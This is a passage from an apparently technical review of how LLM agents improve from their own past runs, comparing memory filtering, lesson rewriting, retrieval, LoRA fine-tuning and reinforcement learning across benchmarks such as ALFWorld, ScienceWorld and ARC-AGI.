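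To measure how errors spread, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved scenes but replaced each stored path with the true one. The agent did better with the true paths from the start. The gap grew over time under the store-all and model-filter policies but shrank under the true-outcome filter. With that filter, the agent did slightly better with its own entries than with the true paths after about 2,000 scenes.

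### Deleting entries, and a changing mix of tasks

Besides deleting entries with a poor track record, Xiong and colleagues tried deleting entries that the agent rarely used. On medical records, the program removed an entry if the agent had not retrieved it during a period of 200 tasks. The table shows the results with the true-outcome filter. In the last row, the program applied both deletion rules.

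| Entries deleted | Medical records (%) | Entries left | Driving (%) | Entries left | Network attacks (%) | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 1,012 | 50.9 | 1,178 | 63.3 | 860 |
| Rarely used | 39.0 | 302 | 50.9 | 467 | 61.8 | 148 |
| Poor track record | 42.7 | 784 | 51.8 | 846 | 67.7 | 755 |
| Both rules | 42.9 | 248 | 49.8 | 323 | 63.5 | 82 |

Deleting rarely used entries shrank the databases by 60 to 83 percent and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. Deleting entries based on their track record again hurt performance when a language model was the judge, lowering the driving agent's success rate from 37.0 to 34.0 percent.

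Xiong and colleagues also sorted the medical and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group after another. Performance stayed close to its level in mixed order. On medical records, using both deletion rules worked better than deleting by track record alone, perhaps because an entry that served the first group well keeps its good record after the agent stops needing it. In another test, the medical database could hold only 100 entries, and the agent still did better than with the fixed 100 it started with.

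### Agents that store only their successes

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reports the most favorable results for the simplest method. Its agent, also based on GPT-4o-mini, starts with 4 to 18 human-written examples, attempts a series of training tasks, and stores the full trajectory of every success. Failed runs are discarded because it is hard to tell which steps caused the failure. Ferraz and colleagues likewise found that agents did not learn consistently from their own failures across environments.

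The agent was tested on new tasks from ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL (writing database queries to answer questions) and Wordcraft (a game of combining elements into new ones).

| Database | ALFWorld (%) | InterCode-SQL (%) | Wordcraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| With all of the agent's successes | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| With selection of whole databases | 91 | 78 | 64 |
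| With selection of single entries | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| With both kinds of selection | 93 | 82 | 69 |

On ALFWorld, the agent's own successes helped it about as much as a better model would have. It reached 89 percent after 3,500 training tasks, while GPT-4o with only the human-written examples reached 88 percent. Most of the gain came early, as the agent was already at 84 percent after 100 tasks.

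An early entry influences many later attempts, so databases that start out the same can, by chance, end up quite different in quality. To address this, Sarukkai and colleagues grow five databases at once and replace the worst with a copy of the best each time the number of attempted tasks doubles. This selection added little by itself.

To select single entries, they score each stored run $\tau$ by the results of the tasks that used it:

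$$Q(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i o_i\,f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded on task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is how often the agent retrieved $\tau$ during that task. The final database keeps only the highest-scoring run for each training task. A run that the search returns mostly for easy tasks gets a high score whether or not it helped. That matters less here because the program compares only runs that solved the same task, which the search probably returns for similar tasks. Some successful runs scored poorly because the agent had succeeded despite bad decisions, which it then copied in other tasks.

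Chance also strongly affects other self-improving agents. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three web-browsing benchmarks. Results varied between runs even without memory, and learning from past runs could widen the variation. The gains also depended on the usual task order, which runs from easy to hard. An agent that starts with the hard tasks has few stored successes to help with them.

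### What repeated rewriting does to good lessons

Raw trajectories are long, so many systems have a model condense them into lessons and revise the lessons as new runs arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with correct solutions as the only input. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles, revising them after each one. After ten rounds it solved only about 53 percent of them. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. (The abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54 percent, but the body of the paper gives 54 percent as the share it solved.)

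The fall from 100 percent overstates the harm. Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and it might have missed some of them on a second try even without memory. They also ran the test ten times on 33 puzzles, and GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of revision and 38.5 percent after ten rounds. A loss of 20 points is a fairer estimate, and it is still large given that the lessons came from correct solutions.

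They then varied what the model could do when it updated the lessons.

| Updates allowed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
| Add only | 50.0 |
| Add and delete | 64.0 |
| Add only, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0 |
| No lessons, raw solutions kept | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but showing the model its earlier lessons did about as much harm. Banning rewriting while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained 20.0 points over adding alone. A model that reads its earlier lessons can carry a mistake from one into the next.

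Revised lessons went wrong when the model merged puzzles of different kinds into one lesson or dropped the condition under which a lesson applied. On ALFWorld, lessons from simple placement tasks misled the agent on tasks that also required cleaning. On WebShop, a simulated online store, one stored workflow kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the item, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so prompt length wasn't the cause.

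Newer models with full control over their own memory showed a similar pattern on the puzzles.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Part of each decline is probably chance, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its no-memory score, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell back to its no-memory score or below.

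An agent can avoid stale lessons by writing new ones for each task. The system of Wang and colleagues stores only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the agent the retrieved runs or has a model write advice from them, and it discards the advice afterward. Over nine combinations of model and benchmark, the agent completed 59.9 percent of tasks with this system, compared with 53.5 percent with stored trajectories, 49.0 percent with stored lessons and 49.3 percent with both. Keeping the advice for later tasks hurt the weaker model most. On ALFWorld, it lowered Llama-4-Scout's completion rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 96.0 to 92.7 percent.

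### Judging how a run went as well as how it ended

A successful run can be a poor example if the agent wandered or repeated itself on the way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, present TQG-Exp, a system that gives each run a loss, where lower is better:

$$L=(1-y)+(1-\mathrm{PQ})$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\mathrm{PQ}$ measures process quality from 0 to 1. $\mathrm{PQ}$ is lower if the run is longer than others on the same task, contains invalid commands or loops, or goes wrong early. Every success has a loss below 1 and every failure has a loss of at least 1, so process quality can change how successes rank against each other but can't move a failure ahead of a success.

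The system also attempts each practice task with and without retrieved entries, and credits the entries only with the difference in results. This corrects a weakness of the score $Q$, since an entry gets no credit on a task that the agent solves equally well without it.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average success rate across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld was 58.2 percent without stored experience, 80.8 percent with MemRL (the strongest competitor) and 85.3 percent with TQG-Exp. On ALFWorld tasks in new rooms, TQG-Exp led MemRL by only half a point, but it used about 49,000 tokens per task compared with MemRL's 125,000. In a version without full trajectories as examples, replacing the loss with plain success or failure lowered the success rate on those tasks from 89.8 to 79.4 percent, below the 83.1 percent from ranking entries by similarity alone. When a model succeeds on most tasks,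 success alone barely separates good entries from bad ones. With the weaker Qwen3.5-Flash, credit based on success beat similarity alone.

*ContraMem* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from comparisons between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempted the same 200 practice tasks in simulated apps, and the benchmark's checker marked the results. A model then looked for the point where successful and failed attempts diverged and wrote a short rule about it. It could add a rule or make a small edit to an existing one, but it couldn't rewrite the whole collection.

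On 200 new tasks, the three models' average success rate rose from 26.2 to 55.3 percent. It reached 47.2 percent when each model learned only from its own attempts, so most of the gain didn't require several models. The rules also helped a fourth model that had contributed no attempts. Across all four models, they turned 232 failures into successes and 23 successes into failures. In the net-gain formula, $r$ is therefore about 38 percent and $b$ about 12 percent. Deng and colleagues froze the rules before testing, so it remains unknown whether small edits would keep working over hundreds more updates.

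### How much depends on the judge

The most successful of these systems differ in what they store and how they choose it, but they all receive feedback from outside the model on whether each practice attempt succeeded. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote skills before attempting a task had no such feedback, and performed worse than they did without skills.

Only Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of a weaker judge. Replacing the true outcome with a language model's judgment lowered performance by 7.5 points on medical records, 13.9 on driving and 2.7 on network attacks. Sarukkai and colleagues' agent needs the true outcome only during practice, which suits software that a developer can test in a simulator. TQG-Exp also needs it, because a failed run mislabeled as a success, however clumsy, would rank above every run labeled a failure. In the published version of their study, Xiong and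 colleagues call later task results "free quality labels" for stored entries, but the labels are free only if something already checks those results.

In ordinary use, an agent often has no right answer to check its work against. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents that grade their own attempts in this situation store wrong answers with high grades and then reuse them as trusted examples. A few human labels may help. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an expert marks the agent's first ten tasks as right or wrong. The system also counts the successes and failures that follow the use of each stored lesson, and lessons that keep preceding failures lose weight and can drop out.

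An agent can draw a bad lesson even from a correctly judged failure, because a sound decision sometimes fails by chance. Nakayashiki set up 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. One tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. In the key condition, an agent had used the better tool and it had failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, which also had the full record of both tools, chose a tool for the next run. Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time after reading the lesson and 0.4 percent after reading an irrelevant note. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, were clearly affected, while the effect was small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. The rate after reading the lesson fell to 3.1 percent when the model wrote it under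 a neutral instruction, which was the same after success and failure and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

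## Training the model compared with retrieving examples

An agent's past runs can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in those runs more likely, so the agent doesn't need to search for examples or include them in its prompt. A developer can use the same runs for retrieval, fine-tuning, or both.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and its costs

Most of the studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because adjusting every parameter of a model takes a lot of memory. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves a matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

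$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a fixed scale, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the developer can add the scaled product to $W$, so the model runs as fast as before.

Training a model and retrieving examples require the same agent runs, and collecting them is often the largest expense. Retrieval then needs only an embedding of each run. For training, Ferraz and colleagues used one 80 GB GPU for each of their LoRA models, with 10 passes through the data for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which trains a model to work without skills it was previously given, a supervised training run took about 1.25 hours.

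Retrieval takes more compute each time the agent acts, because the model has to read the examples. The table shows this for Ministral 3-8B with frozen parameters on the 134 ALFWorld test tasks.

| Examples | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per task | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 2,770 |
| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 2,928 |
| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 3,556 |

Adding two examples made the prompt six times as long but raised the total time by only 6 percent, because the agent took fewer steps. Without examples, it failed most tasks and kept going almost to its limit of 50 steps. An agent that already finishes its tasks would save fewer steps, so the longer prompt would slow it down more.

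A database is also easier to update than a model's parameters, and switching to a new model means repeating the training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches on domains and facts that change over time. Methods that change only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Methods that train a model to imitate better outputs accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for the model's own attempts, handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

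### Trained on easy tasks, tested on hard ones

Ferraz and colleagues reused their split into easier and harder task types (in ALFWorld, cleaning is easier and heating is harder). They fine-tuned four models on successful runs of only the easier types and tested them on new tasks from both groups. When the agent used retrieval, it read two runs from the same group as the test task.

They also trained a version of each model with two retrieved runs in every training prompt. The table shows success rates for Ministral 3-8B.

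| Method | ALFWorld, easier (%) | ALFWorld, harder (%) | ScienceWorld, easier (%) | ScienceWorld, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, examples added at test time | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with examples, examples at test time | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

After fine-tuning alone, the model completed nearly all ALFWorld tasks of the kinds covered in training but failed about two-thirds of the others. When the training prompts included examples, it completed one fewer of the 73 tasks of the covered kinds, but 54 of the 61 others, up from 21. Training with examples also beat adding them only at test time by 13 tasks, far more than chance would explain. On ScienceWorld, the same comparison showed a gain of 9 tasks out of 64, a borderline result (one-sided p = 0.047).

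The other three models show the same pattern on the harder ALFWorld tasks but not always on ScienceWorld.

| Model, harder tasks | Retrieval only (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Examples added at test time (%) | Trained with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B, ALFWorld | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, ALFWorld | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
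| Gemma 3-4B, ScienceWorld | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 6.2 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

Gemma 3-4B is the clearest exception. Nothing helped it on the harder ScienceWorld tasks, although training with examples raised its score from 8.2 to 31.8 percent on the easier ones. Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 86.3 to 84.9 percent on the easier ALFWorld tasks, a difference of one task. Ferraz and colleagues also write that every form of fine-tuning beat retrieval alone on the easier tasks, but on ScienceWorld retrieval alone beat fine-tuning alone for both Ministral and Gemma.

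The comparison between fine-tuning alone and retrieval alone gives retrieval an advantage on the harder tasks, because the database held runs of heating and cooling tasks and the fine-tuned model was not trained on any. A developer who has such runs could also train on them. When both methods covered all of ALFWorld's task types, fine-tuning did better, with Qwen 2.5-7B scoring 94.1 percent with fine-tuning and 83.6 percent with retrieval. The harder-task results therefore apply to new kinds of tasks that arise after training, when someone has recorded a few runs but not retrained the model.

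Longer training might also have narrowed the gap. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, success on unfamiliar task types often kept rising well past 10 epochs (passes through the data), even as error on held-out runs increased, which is usually a sign of overtraining.

### Why examples in the training prompts matter

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the following loss, where $h_t$ is again the history and $a_t$ is the action in the recorded run:

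$$L=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The prompt doesn't contain the procedure, so the model can predict the next action only by storing the procedure in its parameters. Once it has learned that a mug goes to the sink before the shelf, it has no reason to look anywhere else for the order of steps. Training with examples adds the retrieved runs $m$ to the prompt:

$$L=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid m, h_t)$$

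When the training prompts include retrieved runs, the model can predict the action by finding the matching step in a retrieved run and changing the objects. This lowers the loss, so training can teach the model to do it, and the habit also works on tasks that the training runs never covered. Memorizing procedures lowers the loss too, so the model may still do that.

Gemma's ALFWorld results support this account. Examples barely helped the model with its original parameters or after ordinary fine-tuning, but it reached 73.8 percent after training with examples on other task types. It hadn't practiced heating or cooling in any of these conditions, so training with examples must have changed how it used them.

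### Changing what the database holds

If a model has learned to use examples, its success should depend on what they contain. Ferraz and colleagues tested this by keeping the trained Ministral models fixed and changing the database of examples. The table shows success on the harder tasks, averaged over three runs, for the model trained without examples and the one trained with them.

| Database at test time | ALFWorld, trained without (%) | ALFWorld, trained with (%) | ScienceWorld, trained without (%) | ScienceWorld, trained with (%) |
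|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs of the harder types | 68.3 | 91.8 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Five runs of each harder type | 50.8 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Runs by a 70-billion-parameter model | 65.6 | 90.2 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| The agent's own first attempts | 31.1 | 60.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Runs of the easier types only | 29.5 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Empty | 31.1 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

When the database was empty, the models trained with and without examples did equally well on ALFWorld, so the advantage of training with examples came entirely from using them at test time. On ScienceWorld, the model trained with examples did much worse than the other when it had none to retrieve, which suggests that it had come to rely on them. Leaving the examples out of some training prompts might prevent this, but these experiments didn't test that.

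On ALFWorld, the model did nearly as well with 15 runs in its database as with 1,805, and on ScienceWorld it did at least as well with 65 as with 1,254. The model trained with examples also benefited more from runs of the wrong type on ALFWorld, as did the other models that Ferraz and colleagues tested this way. Qwen 2.5-7B-1M completed 60.7 percent of the harder tasks with only easier runs to read, compared with 21.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Training with examples gave no such advantage on ScienceWorld.

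The result for self-made databases is more surprising. Each entry was an attempt by the original, untrained Ministral at one of the test tasks, and on ALFWorld all 61 attempts had failed. Reading them still raised the success rate of the model trained with examples from 30.6 to 60.7 percent. Part of the gain may come from seeing which cupboards the agent opened in a failed attempt at the same task and what was in them. On ScienceWorld, where nearly half of the attempts had ended with the lowest possible score, reading them didn't help, and it made the model trained without examples worse.

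### What small models can show

The four main models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two of them completed none of the harder ALFWorld tasks unaided. Current large models have a much higher baseline and may need less training in how to use examples. In the second table, the model worst at using examples gained the most from the special training (70 points over adding examples at test time), while the two Qwen models, which already used them fairly well, gained about 20. If that trend holds, a large model would gain less still, but none of these tests includes one. Developers also can't freely retrain many of the strongest models because their owners don't release the parameters.

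The harder tasks had matching runs in every row of the table except the last two. Without them, Ministral trained with examples scored 41.5 percent on ALFWorld and 9.4 percent on ScienceWorld. The method teaches a model to follow a good example of a new task, but someone still has to supply that example.

### The same experience in the prompt or the parameters

A fairer comparison uses the same material for both methods. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, made this comparison with phone agents built on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They split each agent's past runs into four kinds of item, then either showed the items to the model as notes or fine-tuned it on them. On a simulated phone, one agent's success rate rose by 8.0 points when all the items were given as notes and by 7.1 points when they were all used for fine-tuning.

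Training and notes nearly tied overall, but which worked better depended on the kind of item. Locators, which record where a button or field is on a screen, added 6.7 points as training data and 1.8 as notes. Procedures, which are short sequences of actions, added 1.0 point as training data and 5.2 as notes. State facts, which give a condition that must hold before an action works, were also better as notes, by 4.1 points. Lessons from corrected mistakes were slightly better as training data, but the difference was often small enough that chance could explain it. Using the better method for each kind of item scored 3.5 points higher on average than using the better single method for all of them.

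Wu and colleagues argue that whether training or retrieval works better for an item depends on how often it recurs in unrelated tasks and how much its use depends on the current situation. A search field stays in the same place whatever the user wants, so a fixed habit of tapping there is nearly always right, whereas a procedure for saving a city in a weather app is right only on one screen. They report that a rule based on these two properties predicted the better method in all 24 test cases. But those cases are four kinds of item, each tested with three models in two environments, and the results for each kind were much the same every time, so they amount to little more than four independent tests.

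The finding is relevant to the phone agent of Zhou and colleagues, whose action database consists largely of locators. If Wu and colleagues are right, the same entries might have helped more as training data, but the agent would then need retraining whenever an app moved its buttons.

Notes also transferred better between models than training did. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points from reading procedures recorded by a model of another family and lost 7.5 when it trained on them. Wu and colleagues think that training on another model's behavior pulls an agent away from what it can already do. This doesn't always happen, since Ferraz and colleagues trained successfully on runs by a scripted program, but the text commands in their games are much simpler than taps on a phone.

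Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, tested a larger model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, on moving a simulated robot arm to a cube. Tu registered the main hypotheses before training. Training on runs that included lessons from past attempts raised success by 1 point over training on the actions alone. Putting the lessons in a fine-tuned model's prompt raised success by 34 points, and the original model, without fine-tuning, reached 48 percent success with the same lessons. The comparison somewhat favors the prompt, because the retrieved lessons came with camera images while the training text had only their gist. On a harder task, the advantage of retrieval was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

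### Reinforcement learning on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared putting past runs in the prompt with reinforcement learning while an agent worked through a series of related tasks. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task 16 times at once, and only this first round counted toward its score. It could then learn from the attempts before moving on. The main training method was GRPO, which makes the actions in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. When past runs were used instead, the prompt held earlier successful attempts from the same environment, up to a length limit, without a similarity search to select them.

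| Environment | No learning (%) | GRPO (%) | Past runs in prompt (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one software project | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| File tasks in AppWorld | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measurements in ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Putting past runs in the prompt helped more than training in three of the four environments. Adding GRPO training to the past runs raised the average by another 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The gain from GRPO was larger, 6.3 points, when the prompt also included failed attempts.

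With past runs in the prompt, the agent spent fewer steps looking up code or documentation, but it also skipped checks that the current task needed. Training the model with GRPO as well restored some of those checks. In one task, the agent had to request each roommate's share of an electricity bill. With past runs alone, it read its requests back before finishing in 6 percent of attempts, and 10 of 16 attempts passed. With GRPO as well, it read them back in 44 percent of attempts, and all 16 passed.

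Each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, which is little to train on. GRPO alone matched putting past runs in the prompt only in the database series, which was the longest. With more practice, training can outperform prompting. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, a model with skills in its prompt succeeded 67.5 percent of the time. Supervised training on runs that used the skills raised this to about 85 percent with no skills in the prompt, and adding GRPO afterward raised it to about 96 percent. GRPO alone reached about 92 percent. *SKILL0* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to move skills into the parameters, gradually removing them from the prompt during training. Ferraz and colleagues instead train the model to depend on its examples.

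*Continual-ARC* (2026) found that training the model worked better than storing experience outside it, even with little data. On a stream of 200 puzzles, a model trained with a method called DAgger improved measurably, while most agents that stored their experience did not. However, the trained model had help that the others lacked, because in DAgger a stronger teacher shows the model what it should have done in the situations it got into.

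### Training only the search

A developer can also keep the main model frozen and train a small model to choose the agent's examples. *ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stores short skills and lessons from past runs and links similar entries. For each new task, the search starts from the nearest entries, spreads along the links, and ranks what it finds by a mix of similarity and past usefulness. The small model, called a copilot, sets how far the search spreads and how much past usefulness counts, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

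During training, the agent attempts each task with and without the retrieved entries, and the copilot's reward is

$$r=(s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}})+\eta\,s_{\text{with}}$$

where $s$ is the task score and $\eta$ is a fixed weight. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a rescued failure earns $1+\eta$, a success that would have happened anyway earns $\eta$, and a broken success costs 1. Subtracting $s_{\text{without}}$ doesn't change which settings are best for the copilot, because that score is the same whatever it picks. The subtraction matters for the entries, whose usefulness ratings come from the same reward, much as in TQG-Exp. But every entry in a retrieved set gets equal credit, so a useless entry can ride along with a good one.

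The table gives average scores on ALFWorld and AppWorld. S3 is another search agent trained by reinforcement learning, and it was the strongest competitor.

| Method | Qwen3-32B (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| S3 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
| ExpHarness | 53.4 | 62.3 |

The gains over no memory are large, partly because the agents had no hand-written examples showing the task format. Feng and colleagues removed the links, the usefulness ratings and other parts one at a time, and each removal lowered the scores. They didn't test a version with the two numbers fixed, so it is unknown how much training the copilot contributed.

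Other 2026 systems train different parts of the search or replace it. *UpliftMem* handles shared credit by estimating how much a whole set of entries raises the agent's success, and it runs extra trials where they are most likely to improve the choice of entries. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* trains a small network to follow the state of a long task and pick skills for the next step. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* replaces the search with a small model that writes new guidance for each problem. That model is trained on how well the frozen agent performs with the guidance.

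A trained search can still help after the model it was built for is replaced. Feng and colleagues found that moving both the stored entries and the copilot to a different model brought results closer to those of a system trained for that model than moving only one of the two, though a gap remained when they moved from a larger model to a smaller one. They compared ExpHarness with other ways of supplying text to a frozen model, but not with fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the same runs, so their results don't show whether training the search can replace training the agent.
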